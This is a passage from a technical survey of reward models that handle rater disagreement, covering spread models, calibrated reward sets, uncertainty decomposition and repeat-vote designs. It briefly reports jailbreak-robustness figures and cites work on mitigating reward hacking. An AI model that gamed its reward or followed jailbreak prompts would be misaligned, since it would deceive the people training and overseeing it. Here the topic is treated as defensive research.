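The predicted spreads also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The version with evenly spaced scores did so for 32% when it ranked answers by the mean of their predicted scores, but for only 13% when it ranked them by the first percentile, which penalizes answers that some raters would strongly dislike. With first-percentile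 ranking, the model was about as accurate as the ordinary one at picking helpful answers (66% against 68%).

The hidden context in this experiment was a difference in instructions, which split the data neatly in two, but differences between people are less tidy. The model's ignorance needs a separate estimate, because the spread is not meant to represent it. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread would remain even with unlimited data.

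Zhang and colleagues tested spread models on real disagreements between raters. A mean-and-variance model trained in the original way identified sharply divided comparisons with an AUROC of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. But it predicted individual votes much less accurately than ordinary models (53% against about 65% on MultiPref).

Their own version uses the strength of each preference. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between a rater's values for two answers as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. These fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the scores, because doubling all the means and spreads would change the predicted number of ties. This version matched the ordinary models' accuracy and raised the AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, the best result was 0.648, from a model that predicts how many raters will give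 each score from 1 to 5 and counts an answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

These results are better than chance but weak. An AUROC of 0.648 means that the model ranks a divided comparison as less divisive than one that isn't divided 35% of the time. Suppose 15% of comparisons are sharply divided, and the divisiveness scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If a developer sets the threshold to catch half of the divided comparisons, only about 23% of the flagged ones will be divided, compared with 15% if comparisons were flagged at random.

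Part of the difficulty may be that a normal distribution has only one peak. If half of all people value an answer at +3 and half at −3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation places most people near the middle, where there is nobody.

*Diffusion Reward Models* drops the assumption that scores have a single peak. Its model starts from a random number and refines it step by step into a score for an answer. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of scores that can have any shape. On HelpSteer2, the predicted helpfulness scores had several peaks for 38% of the answers that raters scored within one point of each other, 56% of those with a wider range, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The share rises with disagreement, as it should, but the 38% figure means many false alarms. The human helpfulness ratings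 formed separate clusters for 28% of answers, but each answer had only a few ratings, so some of these gaps will have arisen by chance.

### Using two thresholds to fix the scale

Fang and colleagues fix the scale of the mean-and-variance model with two extra labels for each answer. One label records whether the answer's value reaches a low threshold, say "acceptable", and the other whether it reaches a higher one, say "good". If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching thresholds t₁ and t₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to them, then

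s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁

These two equations have two unknowns, so they have exactly one solution for each answer. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 16% find it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, which gives a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If 60% find another answer acceptable and 40% find it good, its mean is also 0 but its spread is 3.9. The two answers would split the vote evenly in a direct comparison, but the threshold labels show that people are much more divided over the second.

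Fang and colleagues trained reward models with these labels on four datasets that record disagreement. After training on MultiPref, their medium-sized models picked the better answer in 78–82% of the pairs in RewardBench, compared with 72–76% for models trained without the labels. The labels did not always help on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where an ordinary model trained on MultiPref scored 59.3% and a two-threshold model scored 58.2%. In reinforcement learning, the two-threshold models remained stable, while the chatbot trained against a plain mean-and-variance model soon got worse.

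Fixing the scale probably did not cause these gains. Doubling all the means and spreads leaves the answers in the same order, whether a developer ranks them by the mean or by a low percentile. But the threshold labels also added information about quality. They came from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek language models that scored the answers, and the competing models did not have them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from these stronger models' scores.

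The meaning of the spread depends even more on where the labels come from. The equations need the share of people who find an answer acceptable or good. In the experiments, a model gave each answer one score, and the researchers set the thresholds at two points in the distribution of those scores. These labels therefore don't show how people divide. Human labels would, but a strict rater and a generous one can rank all answers identically and still disagree about which are good, and this difference would also appear as spread.

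### Several reward functions instead of one spread

A spread shows that people differ over an answer, but it doesn't show which preferences go together. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If three-quarters of people prefer the short necklace answer, functions with a combined weight of 0.75 should score it higher.

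The method does not need the raters' identities or predefined groups, so it can cover disagreements between people of the same age, gender and education. The set of functions can also be small. Halpern and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual shares, and prove that the number of functions needed to keep it below ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many people there are.

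The functions need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose raters split evenly between long and short answers, and also between formal and casual ones. Half might want long, formal answers and half short, casual ones, or half might want long, casual answers and half short, formal ones. Both mixes would produce the same votes on length and on tone. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the true mix, and look for any set of functions that reproduces the vote shares.

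To build one, they train the first reward function on the soft labels, the second on the remaining error, and so on, adjusting the weights after each step. On four datasets, two to four functions together matched the vote shares on new comparisons more closely than any single function that always picks a side could.

This is easy to achieve on some of the datasets. If a share m of raters forms the majority, a function that always predicts the majority answer has a squared error of (1 − m)². Two opposite functions with equal weights always predict an even split, for an error of (m − 0.5)². The second error is smaller on average whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average was 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so even this pair, which contains no information about the answers, would do better than the single function on both. The result is more informative for a dataset of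 Reddit post summaries, where the average majority was 84%.

The functions ranked answers differently, though least on the Reddit data. A developer can train a separate chatbot on each function and then show users several answers, match users to the chatbot that suits them, or pick one at random according to the weights.

### Keeping variation for its own sake

Most of these methods keep disagreement because it makes predictions or chatbots better. By that reasoning, a developer who gets better results from majority labels would have no reason to keep the individual votes. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue instead that preserving variation should be a goal in itself (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself).

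Xu and colleagues build on "human label variation", a term that *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes for cases in which raters really disagree, judge subjectively, or have two or more plausible views. They describe three stages in how researchers have treated such variation. Early language software did narrow jobs, such as labelling parts of speech, and researchers expected experts to agree on the right label, so they treated differences as noise. When researchers turned to everyday language, such as hate speech, they began to treat differences as a signal that could make models more robust. Chatbots now influence people's decisions and political beliefs, and Xu and colleagues argue that this makes the question of whose views shape them important in its own right.

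Proponents of this view want developers to choose raters the way survey researchers choose respondents, by defining the target population and recruiting from all parts of it, and to publish every individual vote. They would also collect ratings and written examples alongside comparisons. They accept that this will cost more. When only one decision is possible, they suggest recording the dissent, as a court does when it publishes the minority's opinion with a binding majority ruling.

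The argument is about what developers owe people, and it doesn't depend on accuracy scores. But it can't show that a particular split reflects different wishes. Xu and colleagues exclude careless and mistaken votes from the variation they want to protect, so developers who follow their advice need a way to recognise such votes. They also treat ties separately, because raters who all choose "tie" agree with one another.

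### Errors in the learned spread

All of these methods learn from how votes are distributed, and errors affect that distribution too. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include one person's random errors of judgement. A wide spread of votes could therefore mean that people want different things, or that they want the same thing but judge it unreliably.

Suppose an answer uses the Sieve of Eratosthenes for the wrong mathematical problem, and 40% of raters miss the mistake and prefer that answer to a correct one. A pairwise calibrated set must then give 40% of its weight to reward functions that score the wrong answer higher, because calibration means matching the votes. A chatbot trained on one of those functions would learn to produce plausible mistakes, and a system that samples from the set would present the wrong answer as one of several legitimate views.

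Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme functions, which disagree with the population far more than necessary, without losing much calibration. But a function can be extreme because it reproduces errors or because it represents a minority with unusual wishes, and the procedure treats both alike. Reliability weights have the same problem when they reduce a sincere dissenter's influence.

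One defence of this view is that errors explain only a minority of split votes. Zhang and colleagues found visible mistakes in the chatbot's answers in fewer than a quarter of the split votes they sorted. However, this count misses raters' own errors, such as hurrying or clicking the wrong button, because they leave no trace in the text.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that error is still hard to separate from real variation, though raters' explanations help. In one of their examples, 100 raters were given the statement that technological advances come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do. Of these, 82 judged that it follows, 17 that the first statement leaves it open, and one that the two statements contradict each other. The 17 probably had a reasonable doubt about whether a general pattern must hold for electronics, and the single vote for contradiction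 looks like a slip. A model that learns to predict these vote counts learns the doubt and the slip in the same way.

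## The view that a trained model can tell the two apart

The methods so far measure either how people disagree or how little a model has learned. Some researchers want one trained model to measure both. A developer could then collect more votes on comparisons where the model has learned too little and preserve the disagreement where people are divided.

### A spread for people and an ensemble for ignorance

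The simplest design combines a distributional reward model with an ensemble. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model a new final layer that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and coherence. The reward is a weighted sum of the quality scores. They measure aleatoric uncertainty as the sum of the variances and attribute it to differences between people and to changes in one person's mood or situation. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they trained three such models with different random seeds and took the largest gap between any two models' rewards.

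The new layer raised one starting model's score on RewardBench from 84.4 to 89.9 and a stronger one's from 92.5 to 92.9. A version that predicted a single value for each quality reached 88.3, so most of the first gain did not depend on the spreads. The version that Lou and colleagues preferred for measuring uncertainty scored 87.6.

The uncertainty scores were more useful for training chatbots. After reinforcement learning on all rewards, a chatbot's answers beat those of its starting version 60.2% of the time, and penalising answers with uncertain rewards raised this figure considerably. In another training method, the reward model ranked the chatbot's own answers. Training on all the ranked pairs worked badly, but keeping only the more certain half gave better results than a reward model built to suit that chatbot. (GPT-4 did the judging.)

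The scores do identify unreliable rewards, but that doesn't show that one measures human variation and the other measures ignorance. One of Lou and colleagues' tests suggests they don't. It used numerical calculations as unfamiliar material, because language models of the time were weak at them. The ensemble members' predictions diverged, as they should. But the spread predicted by a single model also grew a lot, although people are hardly more divided over arithmetic than over ordinary chatbot answers. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty are usually hard to distinguish, and they suggest filtering out answers with a high level of either.

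The training data may explain this. The models learned from the early release of HelpSteer2, which had only combined scores, so the spread had to come from differences between answers that they could not tell apart.

Suppose a model treats a large group of answers alike. In the first case, raters agree on every answer, giving half of the answers a 4 and the other half a 2. In the second, raters split evenly between 4 and 2 on every answer. If the data contain one rater's score for each answer, the best-fitting prediction in both cases is a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the data contain the raters' average instead, the predicted standard deviation in the second case is near zero, even though raters disagree about every answer.

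Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, prove a general version of this for calibrated models:

predicted variance = average of the true variances + variance of the true means

A predicted spread contains both terms, each an average over the inputs that the model treats alike. The first is real variation in the scores for the same answer. The second comes from the model grouping different answers together, and a better model would remove it.

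Differences between ensemble members can also be interpreted in more than one way. Lou and colleagues treat them as a sign of ignorance, while Halpern and colleagues deliberately train a set of reward functions to differ in the way people do. The outputs of the two sets can look the same, so what the differences mean depends on how the members were trained. The predicted spread can also follow quality instead of disagreement. When Fang and colleagues trained a plain mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2, its means and spreads were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened only after they added the threshold labels.

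*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) still uses the simple reading, treating the variance between several people's reward labels as aleatoric and the variance within an ensemble as epistemic. Collecting several labels for each case avoids part of the problem. But the method assumes that the two uncertainties together limit how wrong the reward can be, and an error shared by all the raters and ensemble members would break that assumption.

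### Predicting two raters at once

A model can separate disagreement from ignorance more reliably when it is trained on pairs of votes on the same comparison. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question, and let it see the first answer when it predicts the second. They compare this to a student copying from a neighbour, which doesn't help a student who already knows the material. The amount that seeing the first answer improves the prediction of the second therefore shows how much the model didn't know.

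Suppose two raters, chosen at random, compare answers A and B, and the model gives each rater a 50% chance of choosing A. It may have learned that the population splits evenly. In that case the first rater's vote carries no news about the second, and both choose A 25% of the time. Or it may have learned that everyone agrees, without having learned which answer they prefer. The first vote then settles the second, and both choose A 50% of the time. The covariance of the two votes captures the difference:

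covariance = P(both choose A) − P(first chooses A) × P(second chooses A)

This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the known even split and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the unknown consensus. Intermediate cases fall in between:

| Possible population shares for A, equally likely | Forecast for the second rater if the first chooses A | Chance that the raters differ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 50% | 50% | 0 |
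| 30% or 70% | 58% | 42% | 0.04 |
| 5% or 95% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.20 |
| 0% or 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |

The covariance equals the variance of the population share across the possibilities the model has not ruled out. In the second row, both shares are 0.2 from the average, so the covariance is 0.2² = 0.04.

The two votes come from different raters, so the covariance measures the model's ignorance of the population share. It does not measure disagreement between people. A population that is bitterly and evenly divided has a covariance of zero once the model has learned about the division. The disagreement appears in the third column instead, as the chance that two raters choose differently. (Two votes from the same rater would answer another question, whether that person's choice is stable.)

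Johnson and colleagues prove that this works if the two votes are independent draws from the same population and the model is calibrated on pairs. A model is calibrated on pairs if, among all comparisons with the same prediction, each combination of votes occurs as often as predicted. Such a model is also "second-order calibrated", which means that among comparisons with the same prediction, its forecast for a single vote equals the average population share, and its predicted covariance between the two votes equals the variance of the shares around that average. Unlike ensembles and Bayesian methods, the theorem does not depend on assumptions about how population shares vary from one prompt to the next.

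In practice, the two votes can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a company sends each comparison to one of two offices, and raters in one office like long answers while those in the other like short ones. The two votes on any comparison would then always match. A model trained on them would learn a covariance of 0.25, which would indicate complete ignorance even if the model had learned that the company's raters overall split evenly. To avoid this, the developer would have to draw both raters at random from the whole pool for every comparison.

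The covariance also limits how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Among comparisons with covariance v, the population share differs from the forecast by more than √(v / 0.05) in at most 5% of cases. A covariance of 0.001 gives a margin of 14 percentage points. A covariance of 0.04 gives a margin of 89 points, which is too wide to be useful, so the guarantee only helps when the model is already close to the truth.

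Pairs can also expose a badly calibrated model. Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, and call the forecast q and the true share p. For two independent votes y₁ and y₂,

average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) = (p − q)²

If the forecast is 0.5 and the true share is 0.8, the two raters agree 68% of the time, giving a product of 0.25, and differ 32% of the time, giving −0.25. The average is 0.09, the square of the forecast's 0.3 error. A single vote can't provide this check, because (y₁ − 0.5)² is 0.25 whatever the true share is. Johnson and colleagues use the formula to correct the margins of miscalibrated models. Their example uses a million held-out pairs, about a hundred times as many comparisons as MultiPref contains.

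Their main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labeled by at least 50 people. The models had to predict what share of people would call an image a cat, a deer and so on. For each method, the researchers compared the estimated squared error of the predicted shares with the actual squared error. They repeated the test on a harder version with more classes and with the pixels in the middle of each image scrambled.

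| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network with a Gaussian-process layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its estimate did not change. Its members agreed with one another because they had all failed to learn the same things. The ensemble had trained on the same pairs of labels but treated the two labels in each pair as separate examples, so the advantage of pair prediction came from keeping them together.

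Some pair models overfit the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage them. In a second experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π. Its confidence score should never exceed 1, but in rare cases it reached about 10,000, mostly when the first statement was garbled. Reward models might avoid this failure, because predicting a vote between two answers is simpler than predicting whole sentences, but Johnson and colleagues did not test any.

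### One label is too few, and two leave gaps

A larger dataset does not make up for having only one label per item. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues explain why with an X-ray example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024). In the example, a model predicts a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. The scans that get this prediction might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the labels are half yes and half no either way. With two independent opinions per scan, the ambiguous scans produce all four combinations of yes and no equally often, while the clear scans produce only matching pairs.

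Foglia and colleagues prove the corresponding result for pair prediction. Copying a single label to make a pair does not help, because the copy always matches the original. The covariance for a known even split would then be 0.25, the same as for an unknown consensus, and in general it would equal the total uncertainty. Separating the two parts from single labels therefore requires a further assumption about the data, for example that similar prompts divide people in similar ways.

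They also extend pair prediction from categories to numerical scores, which separates disagreement from ignorance in the earlier case of answers that get a 4 or a 2. The covariance of two raters' scores is 1 if raters agree on every answer but the model can't tell which answers get which score, and 0 if raters split evenly on every answer.

These results are another reason to keep individual votes. MultiPref has four votes per comparison, which form six pairs of votes, and keeping only the majority's choice leaves no pairs.

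A pair of votes still reveals only the average and variance of the population shares. For example, a group of comparisons that all get a forecast of 50% could have either of two makeups. In the first, the true share for A is 30% on half the comparisons and 70% on the rest. In the second, people split evenly on 84% of the comparisons, unanimously prefer A on 8% and unanimously prefer B on 8%. The covariance between the two votes in a pair is 0.04 in both cases, so no number of paired votes can distinguish them. Four votes per comparison can, but the difference is small. All four raters agree on 24.8% of comparisons in the first case and 26.5% in the second, so detecting the difference reliably would take a few thousand comparisons.

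Ahdritz and colleagues generalise from pairs to any number of votes. Their model predicts a whole distribution of possible population shares for each item. It is "higher-order calibrated" if, among all items that receive the same prediction, the true shares have that distribution. They show how to approach this with several independent labels per item:

1. Train an ordinary model and group the items by its prediction.
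2. For a separate set of items with several labels each, count how the labels divide on every item.
3. Use the distribution of these counts within a group as the prediction for every item in that group.

Only the separate set needs several labels per item. If uncertainty is measured by 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for a unanimous population and 1 for an even split, two labels are enough to estimate its aleatoric part. Entropy and the full distribution of shares need more labels. For a choice between two answers and a perfectly calibrated model, the guarantee limits the average error in the predicted shares to 25 percentage points with four votes per comparison and 5 points with 100 votes.

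The number of comparisons matters too. By Ahdritz and colleagues' formula, about 1,300 comparisons with four votes each are enough to estimate how the votes divide within one group to within 5 percentage points on average, with 95% confidence. Ten groups would take 13,000 comparisons, somewhat more than MultiPref has. Smaller samples may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case.

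The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H. They trained a network on 45,000 images with one label each, then used half of the CIFAR-10H images to learn how labels divide within each of 100 groups. The estimates of human disagreement on the other half kept improving as the number of labels per image rose well beyond two. The images whose uncertainty the model rated as mostly epistemic included close-ups and objects at odd angles, which people identified easily. The mostly aleatoric images were generally blurred or ambiguous. One of them, a picture of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear, but people had disagreed about it.

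The guarantee covers averages over groups, which limits what a developer can conclude about any one comparison. Suppose half the comparisons in a group split people evenly, and the other half are unanimous, some for A and some for B. On the 0-to-1 scale, a perfectly calibrated model reports 0.5 of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.5 of epistemic uncertainty for every comparison in the group. The aleatoric figure is correct on average, but the true disagreement is 1 for the evenly split comparisons and 0 for the unanimous ones. Telling them apart requires either more votes on the individual comparisons or a model that draws finer distinctions.

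The averages also hold only for new comparisons of the same kind as those in the data. Reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot toward answers that the raters never saw. A reward model that separates the two uncertainties well on held-out comparisons may therefore fail to do so during this training, when a warning of ignorance would be most valuable.

### Separate outputs with separate targets

Other methods build the separation into the network. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) studies models that first predict labelled features of a text, such as whether a review praises the food, and then use these features to make a final prediction. "Credal" means that the model represents each prediction as a set of possible distributions, and a larger set stands for more ignorance.

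Their network has two separate outputs, one for each kind of uncertainty, on top of a fixed language model. The aleatoric output learns to match the entropy of the raters' votes. If three of five raters call a feature positive and two call it unknown, the target is 0.97 bits. The epistemic output learns to predict the size of the model's error. The two outputs share no adjustable parameters and receive different parts of the fixed model's representation of the text, so training one cannot change the other.

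Mukherjee and colleagues prove this last property but stress that it does not show that the outputs mean what their names suggest. That depends on the targets, and both have weaknesses when applied to preferences. Vote entropy is too low when there are few raters. For example, four raters from an evenly divided population produce an average of 0.78 bits, although the population's true entropy is 1 bit.

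A more basic problem is that the epistemic output can get the same error target in the two cases a developer most wants to separate. When the model predicts 50%, the error is 0.5 whether the recorded label is 0 or 1. It is therefore 0.5 both when people are evenly divided and when they all agree but the model has not learned which option they prefer. The aleatoric output can still distinguish these cases if something in the text indicates which comparisons divide people.

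Across five datasets, the design greatly reduced the correlation between the two scores without making the predictions worse. The aleatoric score followed the ambiguity in the raters' labels, and the epistemic score responded more to prediction errors and to the amount of data.

In 2026, *Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* proposed a similar design for preference data, called a credal disjoint-head model. One output learns the population's average preference, the other learns an indicator of how widely preferences vary, and training adjusts them along separate paths. The design is meant to distinguish comparisons on which people hold different values from comparisons with too few votes, because an ordinary ensemble tends to treat the two alike.

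The first test used artificial data with known values for both uncertainties. The model ranked comparisons by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than the baseline, and recovered aleatoric uncertainty about as well as the baseline. This is the stronger of the two main results because the scores could be checked against the true values, but real raters may not behave like the artificial ones.

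The second test used comparisons on which human judges disagreed, taken from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of more than 40,000 human-judged samples that include science, programming and several languages. The baseline's two scores were tightly correlated on these comparisons, and the new model's were not. The low correlation is weak evidence that the new model separates the two uncertainties, because their true values are unknown here and random numbers would also be uncorrelated with disagreement. The two uncertainties may even be correlated on real prompts, for instance if contested subjects are also rare in the training data, and a model with uncorrelated scores would then be wrong. Independent tests of what such scores measure are more informative.

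The work also proposes a rule of collecting more raters for a comparison if its epistemic score is high and preserving the disagreement if its aleatoric score is high. In a simulation that held back some of the raters, the rule sent comparisons in the expected direction. The work calls this simulation preliminary and the rule a candidate. Its abstract gives the direction of these results but not their size, so there is little basis yet for relying on the rule.

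### Vote counts as a rival method

A developer who wants to know where more votes would help could look for the comparisons with the fewest votes, which takes much less work than training a model. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) compares this simple rule with a trained model's separation of disagreement from ignorance.

In this method, a language model first forecasts how experts' labels will divide on an item. A small statistical model then estimates how many real labels the forecast should count as, using clues such as how much the forecast changes with the wording of the prompt and how closely the item resembles labeled ones. The method adds the number of real labels to this estimate. For example, if a forecast of an even split counts as five labels, four real labels that split two against two bring the total to nine. A larger total means less ignorance,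 but the predicted disagreement stays high as long as the real labels keep splitting evenly.

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with different biases. The language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and forecast its rolls, and up to ten actual rolls served as labels. The two scores measured different things in this test. The epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the real error of the estimates and 0.08 with the die's true randomness. The aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error.

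Asking the language model how confident it was did not work. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the description contained a weak hint, although its forecasts were about equally wrong in both cases.

The second test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged each of 3,113 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The method started with zero to ten of these labels per item and chose a tenth of the items to receive more. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is too close to 15.0 to count as a difference.

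The near-tie occurred because the forecasts were worth about five labels on almost every item, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts. A trained separation should do better where the language model's knowledge varies widely between subjects. Testing this requires items from such a range of subjects, with many labels each. Lail found no public dataset with both, so for now counting votes is a hard baseline to beat.

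All of these methods leave the human side of the uncertainty in one piece. For numerical ratings, Lail divides the variance of a new score into three parts:

variance of a new score = inconsistency within raters + differences between raters + ignorance of the average

Adding raters reduces the last part, but when each rater scores an item only once, the data show only the sum of the first two. Saravanan and colleagues argue that whether a developer can separate them depends on the format of the question.

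## The view that the answer lies in how people are asked

A rater who picks the short answer about the necklace today may consistently prefer short answers, or may pick the long one next week. Saravanan and colleagues work out which explanations of a split vote a developer could tell apart with unlimited answers in a given format.

They allow three responses to a comparison: A is better, B is better, or neither. The third response, which they call "non-binary", covers ties, refusals, indecision and incomparability. Each rater has a fixed chance of giving each response. A rater's leaning is the chance of choosing A minus the chance of choosing B. It is 1 for someone who always picks A, −1 for someone who always picks B, and 0 for someone who picks each equally often or never picks either.

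Three numbers then describe how a population responds to a comparison:

- Average direction (μ) is the average leaning across raters.
- Persistent disagreement (τ) is the variance of the leanings across raters.
- The non-binary share (α) is the average chance of the third response.

Persistent disagreement is 0 if all raters have the same leaning, even when their votes split evenly. It reaches its maximum of 1 when half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B. These definitions don't use scores, so the results don't depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

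In a forced choice, raters with no preference still have to pick something. Saravanan and colleagues assume that they pick at random, with equal chances. The share of votes for A is then (1 + μ)/2, which depends on neither τ nor α. An even vote therefore fits three very different populations:

| Population | Votes for A | Two raters differ | One rater differs when asked again | "Cannot choose", if offered | τ | α |
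|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody can choose | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Mixtures of the three also fit, and an uneven vote is ambiguous too. If A wins 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4, but τ could have several values. It is 0.84 if 70% of raters firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, and 0 if every rater has a 70% chance of choosing A. If 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% have no preference, τ is 0.24 and α is 0.6.

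Saravanan and colleagues prove that the values compatible with a given vote are exactly those that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The second limit follows from the size of the leanings. A leaning is between −1 and 1, so its square is at most its absolute value, which is at most the rater's chance of having a preference. The average squared leaning is therefore at most 1 − α, and subtracting μ² from that average gives the variance of the leanings. Only a unanimous vote forces both τ and α to be 0.

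Collecting more anonymous forced-choice votes doesn't help distinguish between two populations that produce the same vote share. Any procedure that uses these votes to decide between them has error rates that add up to 100% across the two populations, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

Assuming that undecided raters pick at random makes forced choice look more reliable than it is. If 40% of raters have no preference and all click the answer on the left, while the other 60% split evenly, the left answer wins 70% of the votes. The vote then also gets the average direction wrong. Showing the answers in random order would cancel a habit of clicking on the left, but not a habit of picking the longer answer when in doubt.

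### Asking the same rater twice

Persistent disagreement becomes measurable if some raters judge the same comparison twice. To see why, count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. The product of two votes is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so

chance that two votes differ = (1 − average product) / 2

The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Two raters chosen at random vote independently, and each vote averages μ. The average product of their votes is μ².
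2. A single rater with leaning m votes twice, and each vote averages m. If the two votes are independent given that leaning, their average product is m². Across all raters, it is the average of m².
3. The average of m² minus μ² is the variance of m, which is τ.

The gap between the two disagreement rates is therefore half of τ:

τ = 2 × (disagreement across raters − disagreement within raters)

For example, if two different raters disagree 40% of the time and a single rater changes their answer 10% of the time, persistent disagreement τ is 2 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.6. A 40% disagreement rate corresponds to a vote of about 72 to 28, for which τ can be at most 0.8. So three quarters of the variation in the votes comes from stable differences between raters, and the rest comes from raters changing their answers.

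Johnson and colleagues use the covariance between votes from different raters, which falls to zero once a model knows the vote share. The covariance between two votes from the same rater equals τ and stays the same however much the model learns.

Repeating a question doesn't show why a rater's answer changes. In the example, the 10% rate could arise because every rater wavers a little, or because 20% of raters have no preference and pick at random each time, changing their answer half the time. The data only limit the non-binary share to between 0 and 20%.

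### Adding a "cannot choose" option

The non-binary share is easier to measure, because a developer can add a "cannot choose" button and count how often raters use it. The average direction is still the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. If 45% choose A, 35% choose B and 20% say they can't choose, μ is 0.1 and α is 0.2. But τ could be anything from 0 to 0.79, because nobody has answered twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that neither repeats nor the extra option is enough alone, but that together they determine all three quantities.

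Offering the option to decline on both occasions shows whether the same people keep declining, and whether those who decline more often also lean towards A or B when they do choose. A developer could then distinguish a comparison that everyone sometimes finds hard from one that a particular group can never answer.

The extra labels can still be used in training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with two older extensions that assign a probability to ties. In translation and summarisation, adding labelled ties to the training data reduced performance under the ordinary method but not under these extensions.

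The "cannot choose" result depends on the model's assumption that the button reveals a state that already exists and changes nothing else, which needs checking with real raters. A tired rater might also press it to avoid reading two long answers, making the count too high, while a conscientious one might avoid it because it feels like failing the task, making the count too low.

### From three estimates to three actions

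Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a rule with a threshold for each of τ and α:

1. If α is above its threshold, query: collect richer feedback, or abstain.
2. Otherwise, if τ is above its threshold, personalise.
3. Otherwise, denoise, which means treating the split as random variation to average out.

They check α first as a precaution, so that a developer doesn't average or personalise answers from people who had no preference to report. The theory doesn't determine the thresholds.

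The earlier example shows why repeats may not be enough. With both thresholds at 0.15, as in the paper's test, persistent disagreement of 0.6 is far above the threshold, but the non-binary share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Under the rule, a share of 0.05 leads to personalising and a share of 0.2 leads to querying.

The test used 360 simulated comparisons, with 120 for each of the three actions (denoising, personalising and querying). In the denoising group, τ and α were both 0.02. The personalising group had a τ of 0.35, and the querying group had an α of 0.35. All three groups had the same set of vote shares, so vote shares alone could not identify the right action. Each comparison had 512 single votes, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of votes with a "cannot choose" option.

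With anonymous votes alone, the procedure always chose denoising and was right a third of the time. Repeats identified the comparisons that called for personalising, and the "cannot choose" option identified those that called for querying, but neither identified both. Only the two together reliably showed when to denoise, personalise or query.

These results follow almost directly from the setup. The researchers generated the simulated raters from the constructions in their proofs, and the procedure that used only repeats could not recommend querying. The test confirms that the formulas work on finite samples, but it involved no real people or trained reward model.

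### What the estimates cost

The paper also guarantees that the rule will choose correctly, given enough data. If every true value is at least a margin Γ from its threshold, and the developer accepts a probability δ of any mistake across Q comparisons, it is enough to collect

(c / Γ²) × ln(6Q / δ)

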